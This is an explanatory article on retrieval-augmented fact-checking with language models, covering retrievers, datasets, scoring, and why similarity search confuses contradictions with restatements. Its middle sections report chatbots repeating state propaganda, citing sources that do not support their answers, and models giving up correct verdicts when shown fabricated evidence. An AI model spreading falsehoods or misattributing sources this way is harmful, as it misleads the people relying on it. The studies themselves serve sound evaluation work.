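# Retrieval-augmented fact-checking with language models, and why similarity search misses logical links between claim and evidence

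## How does a language model check a claim against retrieved evidence?

Retrieval-augmented fact-checking uses computers to test written claims. A search system looks through a collection of documents for passages relevant to the claim. A language model, a program that has learned to read and produce text from vast amounts of it, then compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. The general technique of searching first and giving the model the results before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without the search, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. That knowledge stops at some date, and its sources are hard to trace.

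Developers automate fact-checking because false claims appear online faster than professional fact-checkers can work through them. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers on the subject. They describe a sequence of tasks: spotting claims worth checking, finding evidence, giving a verdict and explaining it. They note that developers mostly intend these systems to help human fact-checkers, not to decide independently what is true.

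### One claim, start to finish

Unlike a question, which usually contains the words that lead to its answer, a false claim may not contain the words that lead to the evidence against it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence it offers as a refutation, "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", does not contain the word "Fiji".

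The system first needs a query, which can simply be the claim itself, word for word, though some systems write questions instead ("Where is Kauai?"). A retriever then scores every passage in the collection against the query and returns the top few dozen or few hundred. Passages are short: Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words each. A slower model, the reranker, then reads the query together with each returned passage and improves the ranking. The top handful of passages make up the evidence packet. Finally, a language model acting as judge reads the claim and the packet and outputs the verdict.

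The model judges the claim using only the retrieved passages it is given and what it recalls from training. If the retriever ranks a decisive passage too low to be included, such as 500th, that passage cannot affect the result.

### How passages get their ranks

Sparse retrieval counts shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each query word t that occurs in the passage:

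score = Σ w(t) · tf / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length / average length))

w(t) is large for rare words and small for common ones, and tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The fraction rises with tf but never reaches 1, so a tenth repetition adds very little. The constant k₁ sets how fast the fraction levels off, and b sets how heavily the formula discounts long passages.

Suppose the collection holds just three passages, all about equally long:

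- A: "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island."
- B: "Viti Levu is the largest island of Fiji."
- C: "Fiji is an island country in the South Pacific."

No word of the claim occurs twice in any of the passages, so the fraction is about the same everywhere and only the rarity weights matter. If "Kauai" has a weight of 6, "Fiji" 4, and "largest" and "island" 1 each, passage A scores 7, B scores 6 and C scores 5.

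Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns the query into a list of numbers and does the same for each passage. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Suppose each text has two invented numbers instead of 768, with the claim at (4, 3), passage A at (0, 5), B at (3, 4) and C at (5, 0). Every vector has length 5, so the cosine with the claim is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.60 for A.

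Vectors can match texts that have no words in common. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". Counting shared words reveals little connection between "bad guy" and "villain", but a trained encoder can place them close together. They trained their encoder on questions, each paired with a passage that contained the answer and others that did not, and adjusted it to score the right passage highest. Which texts end up close together therefore depends on the training examples, and a passage can be very close to a claim while contradicting it.

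Hybrid retrieval runs both methods and merges their ranked lists. Their scores are on different scales (for example, 7 and 0.96), so a popular approach uses only the ranks. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, sort passages by the sum of 1/(60 + rank) across the lists.

| Passage | Word score (rank) | Cosine (rank) | Fused score |
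|---|---|---|---|
| A: Kauai, oldest Hawaiian island | 7 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| B: Viti Levu, largest island of Fiji | 6 (2) | 0.96 (1) | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| C: Fiji, island country | 5 (3) | 0.80 (2) | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |

If the packet has room for two passages, dense retrieval alone selects B and C, but C doesn't help decide whether the claim is true. The fused list selects B and A, which both count against the claim. The toy numbers were chosen to produce this result, but they show how a passage near the bottom of one list can still be selected because it ranks high on the other. The constant 60 keeps one list's unusual first-place ranking from dominating the fused results. Cormack and colleagues found 60 close to the best value in their pilot runs, though the exact value made little difference.

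Which method does better depends on the questions. On a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another set, where people had written the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its wording, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%.

Systems search with vectors first because a reranker, though it compares texts more closely, is too slow to run on every passage. A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so a system can compute it once and store it. A reranker has to process the query and passage together, so it must process every passage again for each new claim. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimated that comparing one new question with 40 million stored ones as pairs would take more than 50 hours, while stored vectors and a good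 index cut that to a few milliseconds. Karpukhin and colleagues spent 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors encoding Wikipedia and another 8.5 hours building the index. After that, their system answered nearly a thousand queries a second. Reranking becomes practical once the retriever has discarded almost all the passages. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych assumed, a reranker can process a hundred candidates in about half a second.

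This division of labour has a price, since the reranker can only reorder what the retriever returned.

### Supported, refuted, or neither

The judge's task is close to an older one called natural language inference, in which a model labels the relation between two given sentences. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true when the passage is true. It contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true. In all other cases the evidence is insufficient. Passage B contradicts the Kauai claim because only one island can be Fiji's largest. Passage C fits the claim and its denial equally well, so it is insufficient. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) points out that a fact-checking system also has to find the evidence in a large body of text before it can compare it with the claim.

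In practice, people apply a looser standard than strict logic. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to ask whether the selected sentences gave "strong reason to believe" the claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) also allows small common-sense inferences. For example, if a claim says that 50% of a group was vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January, a checker may reason that a 17-point rise in one day is unlikely.

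Retrieved evidence may neither support nor refute a claim. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" next to a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer. The sentence doesn't settle the claim, because a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call it a refutation. Under the guidelines, the correct label was "not enough information" unless there was more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied Shakira citizenship. Evidence can also be missing only because the collection is incomplete, which is one reason FEVER labels claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia rather than true or false.

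Separating refuted claims from those the evidence can't settle can greatly change a result. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia refuted 1.2% of the claims and didn't have enough information to settle 30.5%. A scheme with only "supported" and "not supported" would have labeled both groups "not supported" and made the model look wrong far more often than the evidence could show.

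If the retriever misses the passage that refutes a claim, "not enough information" correctly describes the retrieved evidence but is the wrong verdict on the claim.

### The datasets

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and marked the sentences that decided the label. About 17% of the claims require combining several sentences, and these are the hardest for a retriever.

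AVeriTeC is closer to what journalists face, because its 4,568 claims are real ones that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions with answers from the web, using only pages from before the claim, as far as they could establish the dates. The dataset's fourth verdict, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are literally accurate but mislead by what they leave out. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset also comes with roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, so that researchers can test retrievers without a live search engine.

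Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia's edit history in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected over 100,000 revisions that changed a fact and had annotators write claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. For example, when an editor updates Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, the claim that Toyota sold more than 5 million Priuses changes from refuted to supported, though the two sentences are nearly identical. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a third of the 488,904 claim-evidence pairs use revisions that annotators invented.

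Several other datasets draw on PolitiFact, an American site that rates politicians' statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The best known, which William Yang Wang published in 2017, has about 12,800 claims. Its main drawback for this purpose, Thorne and colleagues point out, is that the journalists' evidence was not machine-readable, so Wang's experiments used only the claim's text and facts about the speaker.

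### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the system's verdict matches the reference. It makes a system look better than it is when one label dominates, a problem that *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) raises for classification scores in general. In AVeriTeC, 62% of the test claims are refuted because journalists mostly pick dubious claims to check, so a program that always answers "refuted" scores 62% without reading any evidence.

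Macro F1 guards against this. For each label, precision is how often the system is right when it uses that label, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the system correctly identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The lazy program gets an F1 of about 0.77 on "refuted" and zero on the other three labels, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

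Evidence recall measures how much of the reference evidence the search found. FEVER counts a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the system also returned a complete set of the deciding sentences. However, the reference evidence is incomplete. Ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence that experts found without a time limit, so a system can lose points for returning a good sentence that nobody recorded. The problem is worse on the open web, where the same fact appears on many pages. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore match a system's questions and answers to the reference ones by overlap in wording, and give no credit for a verdict when the overlap falls below a threshold. Sound evidence can still fail this test if its wording differs too much from the reference.

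### Where the method came from

The retrieve-then-verify pipeline took its standard form with FEVER in 2018. Thorne and colleagues' system picked the five Wikipedia pages most similar to the claim in weighted word counts, then the five most similar sentences, and passed those to an inference model. The system labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Most later FEVER systems kept the same three stages of retrieving documents, selecting sentences and predicting a verdict, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020).

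The term RAG dates from two years later. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. For a claim x, their system estimates the probability of a verdict y by asking the generator about each top-ranked passage z separately and weighting the answers by the retriever's confidence in that passage:

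p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

RAG's query encoder and generator were trained together on only claims and verdicts, without the labels the best FEVER pipelines used to learn which passages were evidence. On the three-label task, RAG reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for BART without retrieval and 76.8% for the best pipeline. BART's score is surprisingly high for a model that sees no evidence. Knowledge stored in its parameters may not explain all of it, because Schuster and colleagues note that annotators left patterns in the wording of FEVER's claims that let a model do well from the claim alone.

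Lewis and colleagues also found that for 90% of claims, the retriever's top ten articles included a page containing reference evidence, though it did not necessarily retrieve the right 100-word passage from that page. When they replaced the trained dense retriever with BM25, which counts shared words, accuracy on FEVER's development set rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%. They guessed that BM25 suits FEVER because the claims revolve around names.

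## How much does retrieval improve verdicts, and why?

Retrieval gave BART only a modest gain on FEVER, partly because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, a standard part of language models' training text, so a model without search has usually seen relevant material already. With political claims and newer models, the effect of retrieval has ranged from slightly lowering the score to more than quadrupling it. The effect depends largely on what the model could already recall and which documents the search can reach.

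### What a model cannot recall

A language model's parametric knowledge stops at its training cutoff, so it cannot recall later events. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a document can make up for this. They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages about events in 2024 and 2025, after the cutoffs of the seven models they tested, and kept only claims that the models got wrong from memory. Given the right source, Meta's Llama3-8B corrected 97% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 56%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 only 25%. These figures may overstate how well some models use evidence, because every claim was true and a model that tends to answer "true" whenever it sees a document would score well without reading closely.

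Facts that few people write about are also hard for models to recall. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM write 92 news stories containing errors, such as a report of a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They broke the stories into 1,337 single claims and asked the models which were accurate. Without search, the models judged claims about national and international news, such as the date of the Paris Olympics opening ceremony, better than claims about local news, such as a free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts. Yao and colleagues suspect that the training data contains less about local events, but they did not measure how often each fact appears there.

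Retrieval can also find corrections that are missing from a model's training data. A rumour can spread for days before anyone checks it, and a model trained in the meantime may have only the rumour in its data. An analysis published in August 2026 by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, comes close to an experiment on this. Since February, its reporters had asked several chatbot models a neutrally worded question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, and then asked again afterwards. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real before the fact check was published, and all three got it right afterwards. Search is the likely explanation, because the models often cited Full Fact's articles in their corrected answers and a few days is very little time for an article to enter a model's training data.

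A comparison across many false stories supports the same conclusion. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which may be easier to judge for other reasons, and some models may have learned the corrections in training instead of finding them through search.

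Retrieval can also give readers sources to inspect, which parametric knowledge cannot, but this only helps if the sources support the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims in the summaries had no support in the cited pages. In a 2025 study that included the German broadcaster DW, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded four AI assistants on questions about the news and found that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. NPR also found an answer in which Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, when the story came from a video impersonating the magazine.

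### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared several ways of helping models fact-check the same claims. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to reproduce the rating PolitiFact gave on its six-point scale or answer "not enough information".

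Some of the models were plain ones that answered from memory. Others were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, or models with built-in web search. DeVerna and colleagues then reran every model with a few summaries from a curated store of fact-checks. The scores below are macro F1, and those for the curated runs are with six summaries.

| Model | Without the store | With the store | Relative rise |
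|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 | 241% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 | 21% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 142% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 258% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 | 185% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 | 179% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 | 218% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 | 323% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 336% |
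| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 173% |

The study's headline figure is an average rise of 233%, the mean of 35 percentages. Each plain model counts three times in that mean because DeVerna and colleagues tested packets of three, six and nine summaries. Percentage rises are largest where the starting score is lowest. Llama 3.2 11B had the biggest rise, 351% with nine summaries, and still ended at 0.66, while GPT-4o with web search gained 21% and ended at 0.92. Across all the six-summary runs, the average score rose from about 0.30 to 0.83, which is still a large gain.

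The models' low scores without help are partly due to the six-point rating scale. GPT-4o picked the right rating for 27% of the claims, while always answering "False" would have been right for 31%. The scale requires fine distinctions, such as the one between "False" and "Pants on Fire", which PolitiFact reserves for false claims that are also ridiculous. Even the best system in DeVerna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with both web search and the store, recognised only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims. They cite earlier work in which the much older GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when choosing only between true and false.

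Reasoning made little difference. Three of the four reasoning models beat their plain counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth lost 0.03.

The benefit of web search ranged from large to none, depending on the company. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76, most of the way to its score with the curated store. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with search than without, and it linked to a source in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. DeVerna and colleagues call the effect of web search "moderate", which doesn't describe either result well.

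### A store that contains the answers

DeVerna and colleagues built the curated store from PolitiFact's fact-checks. They had GPT-3.5 condense each article into a paragraph and added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. The more than 24,000 summaries covered the claims used to test the models.

A model with the right summary in its packet could therefore match the claim to that summary and repeat its rating without weighing any evidence. The 233% figure measures how well a system finds and reads an existing verdict, not how well it would check a new claim from statistics, transcripts and news reports.

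This task was also easy for similarity search. An article that checks a claim normally restates it, so the claim and the matching summary share names, a subject and much of their wording. DeVerna and colleagues used a small general-purpose encoder and ranked the summaries by cosine distance. The right summary came first for the typical claim and in the top three for 96% of claims. The sentence about Kauai that refutes the claim about Fiji's largest island has no such overlap with the claim.

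The web-search results have a milder form of the same weakness. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its answers, so part of its gain also came from finding a verdict PolitiFact had already published.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish that, because it has no run in which the summaries lacked PolitiFact's verdicts. The results also include a small counterexample. When given six summaries, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right rating only 41% of the time, even though the summaries included the right one for 98% of claims. Larger models rarely had this problem.

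A store of existing fact-checks is still useful because false claims keep coming back. Matching them to earlier fact-checks would save people from doing the same work twice, though it cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked.

### Search makes models readier to answer

Retrieval affects how often a model gives a verdict as well as how often it is right. Yao and colleagues entered claims from GPT-written stories into Google and gave the results to GPT-4, which then declined to assess far fewer claims. It gave more correct verdicts but also more incorrect ones, partly because some of the search results were irrelevant or of poor quality.

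When Google returned no results, GPT-4 often gave a verdict anyway. Yao and colleagues suggest that merely telling the model that the search was empty was enough to prompt a guess. In some cases, an empty search is good evidence that a claim is false. A volcanic eruption in Massachusetts would be widely reported, so finding no reports counts heavily against it. But a rave in a Watertown park could easily go unreported, so an empty search is almost no evidence against it, and the right verdict is "not enough information".

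Models in the PolitiFact study had a similar problem. DeVerna and colleagues wanted the model to abstain when the retriever failed to return the matching summary, but it often gave a rating anyway. The retriever failed on only about 3% of claims in their data, so this barely affected the scores, but such failures would be common on new claims.

Accuracy alone can hide this trade-off. Suppose a model without search gets 40 out of 100 claims right and 20 wrong, and leaves 40 unanswered. With search, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but it also publishes 50% more false verdicts, and any given verdict is no more likely to be correct, since two-thirds are right in both cases.

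Something like this may have happened to commercial chatbots when they gained web search. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly questions leading chatbots about false stories. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood nearly doubled, to 35%. The share that debunked it must therefore also have grown, from roughly half to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the increase in repeated falsehoods to web search and the unreliable pages it turns up, but the models also changed during that year, and the audit cannot separate the two causes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that NewsGuard saw the worst effects during breaking news.

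### When the evidence contradicts the model's memory

A model that judges a claim using retrieved evidence still has its parametric knowledge, which can conflict with that evidence. To test what happens when they conflict, Sun and colleagues asked each model for a verdict on the same claim many times without evidence, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same answer. They then sorted the claims into four groups by whether the model was right or wrong and confident or unsure.

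The claims in this part of the study came from three existing fact-checking datasets. When a model's verdict from memory was wrong, Sun and colleagues showed it the true evidence and recorded how often it changed to the right verdict. When the verdict was right, they showed the model false evidence and recorded how often it kept its verdict. GPT-4o had produced the false evidence by swapping names in the true evidence or rewriting it to contradict the original. The table gives both rates for claims on which the models were confident, with the second subtracted from 100% to show how often a model gave up a right verdict.

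| Model | Right from memory (all claims) | Gave up a right answer for false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer with true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64% | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 49% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 61% | 70% | 31% |

Only DeepSeek-v3 was clearly more likely to accept a correction than to accept a falsehood. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B, false evidence was more than twice as effective as true evidence. (Mistral-7B's last two figures rest on few claims, because it was confident about only 6% of them.)

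For most of the models, retrieval helped least with the errors they made most consistently. DeepSeek-v3, for example, corrected 67% of its wrong answers when it had been unsure, compared with 41% when it had been confident. Even with correct evidence, every model tested still got more than half of its confident errors wrong, so finding the right document does not guarantee the right verdict.

A model that judges claims well from memory can still be misled by false evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-v3. Given the false evidence, both judged about 45% correctly.

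It is less clear what a judge should do here. RAG is meant to make the model follow the documents when its memory is out of date, and a judge has no direct way to tell an altered document from a newer one. Sun and colleagues could count sticking to an answer from memory as a success because they knew which of those answers were right, but a deployed system lacks that information. Its tendency to stick to memory will protect it from a false document but also make it ignore a correction.

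They propose a way to choose that relies on stability. The system asks the model several times for the probability p that the claim is true, both with and without the evidence. For each set of answers it computes

JSD = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the answers vary between runs. If two runs both give p = 0.9, JSD is 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is 0.5. H is 1 at 0.5 and about 0.47 at both 0.9 and 0.1, so JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The system uses the model's answer from memory when JSD is lower for the answers from memory than for the answers with evidence by a set margin, between 0.06 and 0.08. Otherwise, it uses the answer with evidence.

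With five runs of each kind, this method beat all the rival methods that could be run (up to eight) on four of six models. The improvement is small in absolute terms. When half the evidence was false, overall accuracy was between 57% and 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model can also consistently give the same wrong answer, and the method then mistakes that consistency for reliability.

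Most of the seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and size seems to matter. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model responded more to true evidence than to false evidence, while the 8-billion-parameter model responded more to false evidence.

### Chatbots in 2026

Newer products do considerably better on this kind of material. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

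The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise. By Abu-Fadel's count, the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed to challenge it on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15%.

These two rates measure different things. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, though a reader might never click on it. A chatbot's answer was not counted as an outright failure if it raised any doubt, however late. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers in France raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. These mixed answers were more than twice as common as outright failures. With only 15 narratives in the test, one or two that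 fooled several tools at once could shift either rate noticeably.

The AI summaries at the top of search pages also combine a search engine with a language model, but they failed more often than the plain links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Bing's failed on most. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

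NPR did not test the chatbots with search switched off, so its figures measure the whole product and can't show how much retrieval adds. But the figures concern recent events, some only weeks old, and a model without search would often have had no information about them.

Full Fact's results look worse, mainly because of what it asked and how it counted. Its August analysis lists 39 major errors over five months but doesn't give the number of answers its reporters collected, so we can't calculate an error rate to compare with NPR's. Most of the errors concern pictures and videos. For example, Grok mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Searching for matching text is of limited use in such cases until someone has written about the image. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, and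 that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims.

When Full Fact repeated questions after publishing its corrections, five of the errors persisted in at least one model. Two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, although Grok and another Gemini model had by then found the fact check and answered correctly. In another case, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he was not the mayor.

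The charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 civic questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this benchmark, found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A page with last year's rules, or with Scotland's, can closely match a question about voting in England today.

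## Why does similarity search fail to tell a contradiction from a restatement?

Just as an outdated page can closely match a question, a sentence with the wrong figure can closely match a claim. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, give an example with three sentences:

- Claim: "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010."
- Restatement: "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200."
- Contradiction of both: "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010."

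The contradiction shares six of the claim's seven words and the restatement shares only five, but the one word the contradiction changes decides the verdict.

Similarity search can fail a fact-checker in two ways. A contradiction and a restatement may get scores too close to show which one agrees with the claim. Or restatements may score clearly higher and fill the evidence packet, leaving no room for the contradiction. These problems have different causes, though researchers often treat them as one.

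### What an encoder learns from its training

Encoders for dense retrieval usually learn as Karpukhin and colleagues' did, from examples that contrast a query's matching passage with others. For a query q and its matching passage p⁺, training reduces a loss:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, the sum covers all the passages in the example, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. The loss is close to zero when the matching passage scores well above the others.

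What the encoder learns about 1,200 and 1,400 therefore depends on the wrong passages in its training examples. Often these passages belong to other queries, so they are about other subjects. Suppose τ is 0.05, the restatement scores 0.90 and a passage about football scores 0.20. The loss is then about 0.000001, so training on this example changes the encoder almost not at all. If the example also included the 1,400 sentence as a wrong passage, with a score of 0.88, the loss would be 0.51 and training would push that sentence away from the claim.

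Ordinary training data contains few examples of negation. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) finds little of it in MS MARCO, a large set of search queries and passages used to train many retrievers, and suggests that people may avoid negative queries because search engines handle them badly. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also points to the training method, which pushes apart texts with different content, but a statement and its negation have almost the same content.

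Some encoders learn from natural language inference data, normally with the agreeing sentence as the match and the contradicting one as the wrong passage. This training makes it easier to tell contradictions from restatements, but it also moves contradictions away from the claim, so a search for the claim's nearest neighbours is less likely to find a refutation.

### Is the difference missing from the vectors?

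Single examples suggest that reversing a sentence's meaning barely changes the vector an encoder gives it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a long sentence saying that funding for some grants "may" be available. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98. Weller and colleagues found that encoders gave nearly identical vectors to passages that differed by a crucial negation. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) reports the same problem in searches for biomedical evidence.

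These comparisons have a flaw that Frias (2026) set out to remove in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias' test sentences, a typical reversal had a word overlap of 0.72 with the original (shared words divided by distinct words across both sentences), while a full restatement had an overlap of 0.06. In this comparison, the restatement moved the vector further than the reversal in all 180 cases, but the difference in wording alone could be the cause.

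When Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best encoders, a randomly chosen restatement scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So some encoders' vectors reflect the difference, though several encoders did little better than chance. The study is small, with ten sentence pairs per condition and one person's labels.

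Research on image search suggests how a vector can contain a negation that hardly affects the ranking. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. Searches for "no X" and "a X" ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In the "no X" searches, an image without X outscored one with X only about 12% of the time. The query's vector did contain a usable trace of "no", and amplifying it raised that figure to about 66%. The similarity score adds up contributions from the whole vector, and the subject contributed more than the negation. Text retrievers may have the same weakness, though this experiment did not test them.

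### The transitivity argument

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPARSECL* that cosine similarity cannot represent contradiction because it is transitive, meaning that if two texts both resemble a third, they must also resemble each other. In the town example, the claim and its restatement both contradict the 1,400 sentence. If a high score indicated contradiction, both would have to score high against that sentence. They would then also score high against each other, and the claim would appear to contradict its own restatement. Banerjee and Usbeck repeat the argument and conclude that cosine similarity can't express contradiction "even in principle".

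However, cosine similarity is only loosely transitive. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such angles can add up to 52 degrees, which corresponds to a similarity of only 0.62. So the claim and its restatement could each have a similarity of 0.9 to the contradiction but 0.62 to each other, and a search for either would rank the contradiction above the other.

The argument becomes much stronger with many sentences. Take n paraphrases of a statement, with unit vectors u₁ to uₙ, and n paraphrases of its contradiction, with unit vectors v₁ to vₙ. Let t be the average similarity between two different sentences in the same group, and s the average similarity between sentences in opposite groups. Add up each group and subtract one sum from the other. The squared length of the result cannot be negative:

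|Σu − Σv|² = 2n + 2n(n − 1)t − 2n²s ≥ 0

The term 2n comes from multiplying each vector by itself, the term with t from pairs within a group, and the term with s from pairs across the groups. Dividing by 2n² and rearranging gives

s ≤ t + (1 − t)/n

If t is 0.8 and each group has two sentences, s can be at most 0.90. With ten sentences per group the limit is 0.82, and with a hundred it is 0.802.

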